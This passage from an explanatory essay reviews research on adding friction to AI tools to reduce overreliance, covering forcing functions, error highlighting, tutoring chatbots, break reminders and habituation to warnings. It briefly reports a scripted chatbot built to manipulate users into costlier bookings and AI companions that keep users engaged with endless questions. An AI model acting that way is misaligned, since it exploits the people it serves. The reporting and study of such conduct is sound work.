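A ratio of 1 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally readily. The ratio is about 1.8 for the doctors using CORA. It is still 1.8 in the invented example, because those doctors have become less willing to accept advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

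### The carbohydrate experiment

Much of the later work builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They chose the two ingredients from separate lists of about ten items each, so guessing would give the best answer about 1% of the time.

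A simulated AI suggested replacements. The researchers made it wrong on a quarter of the questions, when it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something harmless. Each suggestion came with an explanation, which estimated how many carbohydrates the swap would save and how similar the flavours were. Two ordinary designs showed all this immediately, and one of them added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. Three other designs were forcing functions:

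- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked to see it.
- **Update:** the person made a decision first, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
- **Wait:** the screen said "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

A further group had no AI. These are the results for the first half of the task, finding the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing functions |
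|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance by a quarter. When the AI gave bad advice, people who used it with forcing functions still did much worse than people with no AI. The forcing functions recovered a little less than half of the performance lost to bad advice.

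Accuracy over all questions rose by only one point, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised it by almost five. This is probably because people with forcing functions did about five points worse when the AI was right, a rough inference from the published averages, which adjust for differences between participants. If so, the experiment shows the same trade-off as the invented example with the doctors, but a more favorable one. On the full task, which also required the best replacement, the fall in overreliance was small enough to be due to chance.

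Buçinca and colleagues report that people disliked the designs that protected them best, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. However, they liked and trusted them only slightly less on average, and no single design stood out as the most disliked or the most effective. The stronger evidence is that people resisted wrong advice best when using the systems they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation, and part of it may exist because catching a system's mistakes gives people good reason to trust it less.

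The researchers also gave participants a questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Among people who scored above the median, forcing functions cut overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing functions mostly help people who already have an advantage. However, both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the gap may be narrower than they fear. The high scorers, who gained more, were also the ones who liked the forcing functions less than the ordinary designs.

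### Explanations can make bad advice more convincing

Buçinca and colleagues think explanations fail to stop people from accepting AI advice too easily because checking every explanation takes effort, so people instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would make friction unnecessary by letting people see the system's reasons and spot the bad ones.

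CORA's citations had a similar effect. The doctors rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they accepted its advice 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These last two samples are small, and doctors who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more likely to rate its sources as supporting it.

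*Fool Me Once?* (2024) also found that explanations in words led to overreliance among 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays. Pictures may cause less overreliance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers showed radiologists manipulated AI results. Adding a heat map of the image cut biased decisions among the least experienced readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. A radiologist can check a heat map against the X-ray faster than a fluent paragraph.

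### Tests with language models

Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI and a single low-stakes task. More recent experiments with real language models have had less encouraging results for forcing functions.

Bo and colleagues gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered alone first and then saw advice from GPT-4o, much of it deliberately bad. A control group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the model's less certain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

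Removing the answer was the closest to a forcing function. It helped people resist wrong advice on both tasks, but it slowed them down and did not reliably improve the appropriate reliance ratio. Only the one-line reminder reliably improved that ratio, and only on the logic questions. Each person answered just two questions of each kind, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would still notice the reminder after a month.

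The content of a forcing question also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who had to judge whether an AI's plan and draft for a writing task were ready to use. Some first had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, and a third group did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to people's mental load. Asking both questions was no improvement. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide for choosing between the two.

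In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a scripted chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example into booking a worse hotel for more money. Without help, they went along with 71.7% of its recommendations. When a second program warned them at the moment of manipulation, this fell to 53.7%. Some participants also had to write a response to the warning, a forcing function in the strict sense, but this had no detectable benefit. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

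People who saw the plain warning didn't report being more aware of manipulation than the control group did. The paper describes this result as uncomfortable, because a warning that changes what people do without making them more aware resembles a second layer of persuasion. The warning made people harder to exploit, but it is less clear that it led them to deliberate.

Friction can also increase overreliance if designers put it in the wrong place. *SimClinician* (2025) modelled psychologists working with a diagnostic AI and found that even a little extra effort to depart from the recommendation, such as a confirmation click, pushed decisions towards agreement. The clinicians were simulated, but autoplay relies on the same tendency in real people to accept whatever happens if they do nothing. A hospital that required doctors to justify disagreeing with the software, but not agreeing with it,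 would discourage disagreement instead of uncritical acceptance.

### Deciding first, and hearing both sides

In the "update" design, people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This gives them something to compare the advice with and prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But the order may matter less than this suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources alone, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own.

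Another approach is to withhold the AI's recommendation altogether. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing functions may delay the recommendation but still explain only that option, when people weighing several options need evidence about each one.

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, built something along these lines. They use the term "frictional AI" for decision support that deliberately leaves some of the interpreting to its user. The title comes from Han Solo, who doesn't want to hear a robot's estimate of his chances in an asteroid field. Their system worked in three steps:

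1. An orthopaedic doctor looked at a spinal X-ray and recorded whether it showed a fracture.
2. The software found three similar X-rays from past patients. Two had the same diagnosis as the doctor's, and one had the opposite diagnosis.
3. The doctor compared them with the new X-ray and gave a final diagnosis. The software never gave one.

Sixteen doctors made 288 diagnoses this way, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They changed only 16 diagnoses, 11 for the better and five for the worse. There was no comparison with doctors who looked at the same X-ray twice without this help, which might also have caught a few mistakes. None of the six trainees became more accurate, though they rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did.

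The same research group has tried a "judicial" design, which presents the case for each diagnosis and leaves the doctor to judge between them. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, showed 16 spine surgeons and radiologists two heat maps of each X-ray, one supporting a fracture and one opposing it. Experienced doctors became more accurate on complex cases, though the improvement was only just statistically significant. Less experienced doctors benefited less, perhaps because weighing two arguments is demanding.

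A problem specific to this design is that when there are only two possible diagnoses, the doctor always receives a persuasive case for a wrong one. Fregosi (2025) explains in *How to Explain in XAI?* that the arguments on each side aim to persuade and are not necessarily factual. Juries also hear persuasive cases for the wrong verdict, but they have days to decide. La Rosa and Beretta write in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* that forcing functions may be useless or even harmful when time is critical, but that showing an expert similar past cases might still help.

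### Marking the likely errors

Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT, tested a different kind of friction with the consulting firm Accenture, as described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Business researchers at Accenture had 70 hours to write two short company profiles. They received drafts from ChatGPT and could use as much of them as they liked. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 researchers took part.

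One group saw plain text. A "medium friction" group saw possible errors in orange. Below the draft, they also saw in blue anything the prompt had asked for but ChatGPT had left out. A "full friction" group saw all of this, plus purple highlighting on text that was probably correct because it matched the prompt and other sources.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
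| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first profile | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second profile | – | Not significant | 61% |

People who read plain text missed 31% more errors than the others in the first profile and 10% more in the second. Gosline and her colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of friction best balances accuracy and speed.

The highlighting may have worked simply because it showed people where the mistakes were. The purple text didn't point to any mistakes, and the group that saw it took longer but caught no more omissions. *AI Watchdog* fits this explanation, since the warning helped and the extra writing did not. Guriev and colleagues' results on false tweets also fit, since a warning had a much larger effect than an extra click.

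If the effect comes mostly from the information, someone has to supply it. The tool in the Accenture experiment was hypothetical, and people had helped to place the highlights. The experiment therefore shows what people do with good highlights, but not that software can produce them. When Bo and colleagues highlighted words automatically, based on the model's uncertainty, this affected reliance less than either of their other measures. Gosline has since described systems in which one AI checks another's work and tells the user to take a second look (UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*).

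Even with highlights, the finished profiles were 60 to 80% identical to ChatGPT's drafts. All three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, quotes Gosline's conclusion that people overestimate their ability to spot such errors, so a company shouldn't rely on individuals to catch them.

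### When the machine is right more often than the person

The carbohydrate AI was right 75% of the time, but people using it found the right ingredient at most 57% of the time, with or without forcing functions. They would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The same is probably true of the doctors who used CORA. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA alone answered about 88% of a large subset of the questions correctly, compared with 82.6% for the doctors using it on the full set. *AI Consilium* describes three trials with physicians, and doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of them.

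This is a serious objection to friction, and it gets stronger as AI improves. Take only the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Let r be the share in which the AI is right. Suppose friction lowers acceptance of wrong advice by b percentage points and acceptance of right advice by c points. Accuracy improves only if:

(1 − r) × b > r × c, or b ÷ c > r ÷ (1 − r)

| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right (r) | Points of wrong acceptance that friction must remove for each point of right acceptance it loses |
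|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 78% (the doctors and CORA) | More than 3.6 |
| 95% | More than 19 |
| 99% | More than 99 |

The doctors accepted 35% of CORA's wrong advice. If they had used a system that was right in 95% of disagreements, a remedy that stopped them from accepting any wrong advice would still have made them less accurate overall if it also lowered their acceptance of right advice by just two percentage points, because right advice would have been 19 times as common as wrong advice. Experiments in which a quarter or half of the advice is wrong are therefore a poor guide to what friction would do with a very accurate system.

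Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, such as when the AI is uncertain. This would help if the software could identify those cases. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the lack of a supporting source was a useful warning sign, because CORA was right on only 66% of those questions, compared with 93% of the others. But the doctors already resisted nearly all of the wrong advice that lacked apparent support. Most of their overreliance was on wrong answers that seemed well supported, which a simple check of the citations would also have missed.

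Defenders of friction mostly reply that accuracy is not all that matters. Fregosi expects the ordinary design, with one confident recommendation, to produce more accurate diagnoses than the judicial one, but she defends the judicial design on grounds of responsibility. A doctor who approves the machine's diagnoses every day may stop feeling that they are hers, even though she answers for them. Cabitza and Natali's paper adds that doctors might defer to the software to avoid lawsuits, and that the temptation grows as the software gets better.

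These concerns are real, but a wrong diagnosis harms the patient, who might reasonably care more about getting a correct one than about the doctor's sense of agency. Friction that protects the doctor's autonomy but leaves the patient worse off needs a better justification than how the doctor experiences the job.

One reason to add friction is to preserve doctors' skill, which matters to future patients. If doctors stop interpreting X-rays themselves, they may lose the ability to notice when the software fails, and trainees may never acquire it. *Never tell me the odds* concedes that this loss of skill is a conjecture that still needs strong evidence, but argues that hospitals should assume it is true until someone shows otherwise. Even then, there is an alternative to adding friction to every case. Doctors could read a share of X-rays without AI for practice and use the software without friction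 for the rest.

The argument from values is harder to answer, because two readers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 100 X-rays show a fracture. A cautious reader finds 18 of them, misses two and raises eight false alarms. A less cautious reader finds 14, misses six and raises four false alarms. Both are right 90 times out of 100, but the second sends four more people home with an undetected fracture. Accuracy alone can't determine which reader is better, because that depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed fracture.

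*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations can shift this choice without anyone noticing. People who received recommendations were no better at telling the two kinds of case apart than people who received only evidence. But the recommendations moved their threshold for saying yes, while people without them kept to a steady, cautious one. Withholding recommendations therefore protected people's choice of threshold, an effect that comparing accuracy alone would have missed. A hospital could also protect this choice by deciding openly how many false alarms it will accept for each fracture found and setting the software accordingly. People would then still make the decision, and the hospital wouldn't have to slow down every reading.

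## Should a chatbot make its users do more of the work?

People often ask chatbots for things that have no right answer, such as a wedding speech, a product name or company on a bad evening. Researchers who test friction on these tasks therefore can't measure overreliance. They mostly look at how hard people work, whether the result feels like their own, and how much of it they remember. Few check whether the work is good, which is a serious gap because people can feel proud of writing that others find dull.

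Unlike most forcing functions, the frictions in this newer research tend to leave users with part of the job.

### Six awkward chatbots

For *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots that each required users to do something extra at every turn. Twenty-four people each wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power: one with each of the six chatbots, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. After each paragraph, they rated their workload and sense of ownership from 1 to 5. At the end, they did 50 sums to clear their short-term memory, then wrote down what they could recall of each paragraph and tried to pick out a sentence of their own from four options.

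| Version | What the user had to do | Ownership | Memory of own text, against the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.00 | – |
| Four keys | Hold down four keys at once to see the reply | 3.00 | Recalled more |
| Own answer first | Draft an answer before the chatbot gave one | 3.04 | No clear change |
| Fifteen seconds | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 3.21 | Recalled more |
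| One sentence | Make do with one sentence per reply | 3.38 | Recalled more, recognised more |
| Twenty words | Write at least 20 words and get back about half as many | 3.92 | Recalled more |
| Questions only | Work from the chatbot's questions, with no answers | 4.25 | Recalled more, recognised more |
| No AI | Write alone | 4.71 | Recalled the most |

All six versions increased workload and time. A paragraph took about three minutes to write with the ordinary chatbot and more than six with the 20-word rule or the questions. Each of the six also took longer, on average, than writing without AI. Working alone gave people the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall. They remembered 88% of what they had written alone, 78% after using the questions-only version and 38% after using the ordinary chatbot.

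On this task, people who wanted a paragraph that was their own and that they would remember would have done better to write without the chatbot. But the topics needed no outside knowledge, so the chatbot could offer little except finished prose. For someone writing about an unfamiliar subject, its help might justify more friction. Chen and Gero didn't grade the paragraphs, so their study doesn't show whether any of the extra work improved them.

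### Asking for the user's own attempt first

Two of the six versions made users contribute before they got anything back. In the "own answer first" version, the chatbot commented on the user's draft and then supplied a fairly complete text. People found this version the least frustrating of the six, but it was the only one that didn't clearly improve recall. The 20-word rule kept users writing more than the chatbot throughout. It improved recall but frustrated people the most. One user called writing 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off". Chen and Gero suggest that an early contribution may not be enough if the chatbot then does the rest.

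*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), a study by a mostly Google DeepMind team, tested a similar idea on 398 people. Everyone wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. In the "engage-to-unlock" group, the chatbot began as a tutor that guided users without writing for them. Software checked each draft as the user wrote and unlocked the ordinary chatbot once it detected a position and a supporting claim.

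Making people wait might have had the same effect as making them think, so each person in a fourth group was matched with someone in the third and got the ordinary chatbot after the same delay, regardless of what they had written. Sixteen of them had written nothing when the chatbot became available. Then, without help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages contained an error.

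| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by own work | Unlocked by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

People who had to unlock the chatbot reported more effort than people who used the ordinary one (5.15 versus 4.47 on a seven-point scale). They copied much less text and talked to the AI more. They also judged the passages almost five minutes faster with about the same accuracy, so the two tasks together took no longer.

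Su and colleagues suggest that thinking early on helped people understand the sources, which saved them time later. If so, the people who wrote the whole essay themselves should have been fast too, but they took 21 minutes. Some people may have hurried through the second task because the first had taken so long, but the group whose access was unlocked by a timer wrote for just as long and hurried less. The time saving is real, but neither explanation for it is convincing.

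The requirement to write first probably explains little of the drop in copying, because the clock group copied just as little. Both groups started with the tutor, and most people stayed with it. Of the 98 people who unlocked the ordinary chatbot with their own work, only 46 used it. The comparison with the clock group is a little rough, since the researchers recruited that group later and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays before the ordinary chatbot unlocked.

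Writers' sense of ownership didn't differ reliably between the groups, although all six of Chen and Gero's frictions had raised it. Chen and Gero's participants tried every version and could compare them, whereas each of these writers used only one and may not have noticed that another would have left them feeling less involved. Su and colleagues also measured ownership differently, by asking whether people would be comfortable publishing the essay under their own name. The essays were similar in length and structure, except that people who unlocked the chatbot made fewer counterclaims than those with the ordinary one. Su and colleagues didn't test how well people remembered their essays.

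### Rationing the answer, or leaving it unfinished

A chatbot can also give its answer in a form that is hard to use. The four-key and 15-second versions did this crudely. People felt more ownership partly because the chatbot was such a nuisance that they stopped relying on it. One participant said of the 15-second version, "I just wrote it myself." Others spent their effort on the obstacle, and one described being preoccupied with the "sudden loss of info" when the text disappeared.

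The one-sentence limit worked better. People sent about six prompts per paragraph instead of two, and some asked in turn for a thesis, a claim, an explanation and evidence. People still had to put the paragraph together themselves, which may be why nearly all of them later recognised their own sentence, compared with 63% after using the ordinary chatbot. Both frictions restricted the answer, but with the one-sentence limit the extra effort went into the writing.

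In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) went further and deliberately damaged the AI's answers. They asked six designers to come up with ideas for products that help students, in four tasks of seven minutes each. In the first task, the AI gave its ideas normally. In the second it hid every other word, in the third it showed the words slowly, one by one, and in the fourth it described its idea only as a cryptic metaphor.

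Four of the designers mostly made use of the frictions. They scanned the broken text for keywords, came up with their own ideas while the words trickled in, and treated the metaphors as puzzles. One of them went from the metaphor of a labyrinth to the idea of a maze, and then to a game. The other two designers mostly hated the frictions. One of these two, who had copied the AI's ideas word for word in the first task, said, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on."

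Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two designers. All the participants also met the frictions in the same order, so the designer who gave up on the metaphors may just have been tired. The study describes how designers dealt with friction, but it can't show whether friction improved their ideas, their memory of those ideas or their sense of ownership over them.

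### Answering with a question

The questions-only chatbot did best of the six on ownership and recall, but it annoyed people who had already made up their minds. One participant knew what to argue and needed "information or things to back up my thoughts", but the chatbot kept asking questions. Questions can help people who are still forming a view, but they waste the time of people like this participant.

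Clarifying questions are different because they ask what the user wants, not what she thinks. How much they might help depends partly on what already goes wrong. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data and ran the analysis with software that keeps individual conversations private.

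The researchers counted as friction anything that slowed users' progress towards their goals, and found such friction, all of it unintended, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of those conversations, a vague request led the model to misunderstand, and the problems then compounded. In another 19%, the main problem was the vague request itself. So roughly three in ten of all conversations had trouble involving a vague request. A short clarifying question from the model at the start might have prevented some of this, adding a little friction to avoid a larger amount later.

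Some of the undesigned friction helped users, according to the language model that rated the conversations. It rated friction as productive if the result was clarification, refinement or learning. When users challenged the chatbot's reasoning, 82% of the conversations were productive, and when they corrected a factual error, 77% were. Only rewording a request was productive less often. But a user who can correct a factual error already knows something about the subject, so these figures don't show that arguing with a chatbot would help everyone.

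The ratings also deserve some caution, because they cover a quarter of a million conversations and the researchers developed each measure by checking its labels on only ten. The labels were right only 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until the labels were right on all ten.

Still, the study suggests that chatbot users generally aren't passive. They most often reworked what Claude gave them, and used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial matters and 13% of those with the highest stakes. Adding friction for everyone would mostly affect people who were already doing some of the work.

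Questions can also keep people talking when they might otherwise stop. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that users of AI companions found that each turn ended with another question. When one man said he felt better, his companion asked whether it was "a soft warmth, or just relief". This question adds friction only if he was trying to leave. Answering it takes some effort, but its effect is closer to that of autoplay, which keeps people watching by starting the next video.

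A chatbot can also ask too many questions at once. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which one session with a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs reduced their distress a week later, compared with only filling in questionnaires. Some users valued being challenged and others found it uncomfortable. Users' most common suggestions included shorter replies and fewer questions at a time.

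### A slower reply

Chen and Gero also considered making users wait for an answer, but dropped the idea because a long lockout seemed excessive for a quick exchange. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested shorter waits. They randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that began its reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Half created something, such as a slogan, and the rest worked on advice, such as how a colleague could concentrate better at home.

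The wait had no measurable effect on how many prompts people sent, how much they copied or how hard they felt they had worked. The type of task mattered more. People sent about six prompts when creating something and five when seeking advice.

Their opinion of the chatbot did change. They rated its replies 5.8 out of 7 for thoughtfulness after a two-second wait and 6.1 after either of the longer waits, although the same model wrote all of them. They also found the replies slightly more useful after nine seconds than after two. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five said they had used the time, for example to plan their next request.

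The pause led people to credit the machine with more thought without doing more of their own, which is nearly the opposite of what a designer of friction would want. This effect could encourage overreliance, though people's trust in the replies didn't measurably rise. Tan and colleagues didn't test ownership, memory or the quality of people's final answers.

The designers who had ideas while they waited were working on a task that called for ideas, and a researcher was listening to them think aloud, whereas an ordinary user can spend a 20-second wait looking at her phone.

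### Hints instead of answers

Schools provide better evidence, because a later exam shows what a student can do without the chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the pupils practised maths in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes, one had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and one had a version that gave hints instead of answers.

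| | Practice problems solved, against no AI | Exam without AI, against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot seemed to do well in practice but learned less. The tutor chatbot, which gave hints, largely prevented this harm. But KQED points out that its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone, despite doing better in practice. The tutor also included input from teachers, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, so some of its advantage over the ordinary chatbot may have come from better help rather than friction.

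Later trials are more favourable to AI tutors. In British classrooms, human tutors checked messages from LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching, before pupils saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) estimates a 93.6% chance that this helped pupils apply their knowledge better than human tutors alone did, and a chance of over 99.9% that it helped them more than pre-written hints did. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate admission. Neither trial compared giving hints with giving answers. But the poor results from pre-written hints suggest that pupils benefit from help that responds to them, and that withholding the answer is only a small part of good tutoring.

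Plain access to AI doesn't always harm learning, either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about a new topic and write about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored slightly higher on a test (by 0.25 standard deviations), and the gain remained a week later. Independent graders also preferred their essays. The students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information. AI seems to have replaced some of their typing, whereas the Turkish pupils used it to carry out the procedure they needed to practise.

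AI companies now offer this kind of friction as a "study mode". Glasp (2026) dates Claude's to April 2025, ChatGPT's to July and Gemini's to August. ChatGPT's version uses written instructions that tell the ordinary model to guide students step by step and check their understanding. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. An early test by Furze (2025), in *First Impressions of ChatGPT’s Study Mode*, suggested that the mode still needed improvement. When he asked about the word "synecdoche", the chatbot gave him a string of questions and then a quiz before he could reply.

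OpenAI has tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), students with access scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than a control group. In neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The control group used Google and YouTube with AI summaries switched off, so the trial doesn't show whether study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT. A study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students was under way in March 2026.

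### "Is this a good time for a break?"

In August 2025, ChatGPT began to show a pop-up during long sessions. It told users they had been chatting a while and asked whether this was a good time for a break. Its buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI added the reminder voluntarily, though some laws require such reminders for companion chatbots. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) presents it as a way to keep people in control of their time. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would stop giving direct answers to questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, and would help users think them through instead.

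OpenAI's announcement included no evidence that the reminder works, and the company doesn't appear to have published any since. 9to5Mac (2025) was sceptical for that reason. The nearest comparison is TikTok's one-hour prompt, which also came late in a session and reportedly made almost no difference. Neither of ChatGPT's buttons plainly offers to end the conversation, though a clear way out was the most effective feature of the app one sec.

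*Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026) had 16 people try four ways of taking a break, and nine ranked a simple reminder last. Some of them called it monotonous and easy to ignore. That reminder came with a countdown and had nothing to do with chatbots, so the study is only weak evidence of how users might respond to ChatGPT's break reminders.

It is also unclear how many people need a reminder. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used either a companion chatbot or word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had carried on for at least a few days, compared with 62% of the word game group. But the researchers had assigned people to the chatbot. The people a reminder should reach are those who seek out a companion because they are lonely, and they may find it much harder to stop using one.

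### The ordinary chatbot in the next tab

Most of these experiments kept people from switching to another chatbot. Su and colleagues stopped writers from pasting text to or from other programs so that they wouldn't use an outside chatbot. Even without one, some of Chen and Gero's participants found ways around the rules. One met the 20-word minimum by typing long strings of single letters, and another pasted the chatbot's own replies back into the prompt. At home, a student can switch to another chatbot, and Furze noticed that nothing stops a bored or frustrated student from leaving study mode.

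The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to everyone. More than half of those who unlocked Su and colleagues' ordinary chatbot never used it, though it was one click away. Perhaps they liked the tutor, or perhaps they just stayed with the default. Either way, a default can keep users who have no strong wish to switch. Several of Chen and Gero's participants also said they would like to turn friction on for some tasks and off for others.

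*Not by Friction Alone* (Abadal, 2026) makes a deeper objection, that a chatbot can't make students want to understand an answer by refusing to give it to them. Abadal, a philosopher who teaches, doubts that a chatbot modelled on Socrates can rescue education, because most students don't want to talk to Socrates. Those who most need to be questioned will avoid the tool. If a teacher makes them hand in the conversation, they can have an ordinary chatbot write their side of it, which Abadal is certain already happens.

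She would rather have students argue with each other. Classmates are sometimes difficult, busy or asleep, and she thinks dealing with them teaches patience and humility, which an always-available chatbot can't teach.

Her argument is strongest against friction as a complete solution, which is how she frames it. Many students probably fall between the eager and the unwilling. They mean to learn but take the short cut when they are tired, and friction can help them act on a motive they already have, as one sec does for its users. The Turkish trial also suggests that hints can protect students who would have taken the answers, so long as they practise in a classroom where the laptops provide the hint-giving chatbot, but homework is harder to protect.

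Schools can also train students instead of changing the chatbot. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment that Bocconi University ran with the company on more than 1,000 students. Access to ChatGPT made the students' work better and more coherent, while an exercise in causal reasoning broadened their ideas. The exercise also takes effort, but students who have learned to reason that way can do so with any chatbot.

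## Do people keep thinking, or learn to click through?

Most of the frictions described so far were new to the people who encountered them. In a real product, users would see the same pause every day, perhaps for years, and people respond less to things that keep recurring, which psychologists call habituation. This threatens the whole case for friction, because users soon click through a step that always ends in "yes" without thinking. Two of the earlier studies showed signs of it. Users of one sec turned back less often over time, and Twitter's users became less willing to revise an angry reply as they saw more prompts.

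The best evidence comes from computer security, where browsers and phones have long interrupted people with warnings.

### Warnings people had seen before

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, invited 60 people to what looked like a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap gadget on eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers emailed them a fake notice that the order would be cancelled unless they followed a link to an imitation of the shop's login page.

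Some participants then saw an "active" warning, which blocked the page until they chose to leave or continue. Others saw a "passive" one, a small box that offered no choice and disappeared if they were typing.

| Warning | People | Entered their details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

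The passive warning worked no better than no warning. The two active warnings differed a great deal in how well they worked, and familiarity seems to be part of the reason. Ten of the 19 people who saw Internet Explorer's active warning said they recognised it, compared with four of 20 for Firefox's. Internet Explorer showed a similar page for expired security certificates, and people had seen that page on sites they trusted. "Oh, I always ignore those," one of them said. Across the study, people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it in full and more likely to ignore it. But the groups were small, and each person used the browser they already had, so other differences between the browsers or their users may have mattered too.

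Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning, went back to the email, and clicked the link again four or five times without reading what was on the screen. They concluded that the site was broken, and their passwords stayed safe. An interruption can protect people who aren't thinking if the thoughtless response is also the safe one, but this improves their security without supporting their autonomy.

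### Three weeks of the same screen

Habituation starts quickly. Brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, showed that activity in visual areas dropped sharply when people saw a security warning for only the second time. According to the usual theory, the brain compares each new sight with a model of what it has seen before, and attention falls automatically when the two match. After a rest, the model fades a little and some of the attention returns.

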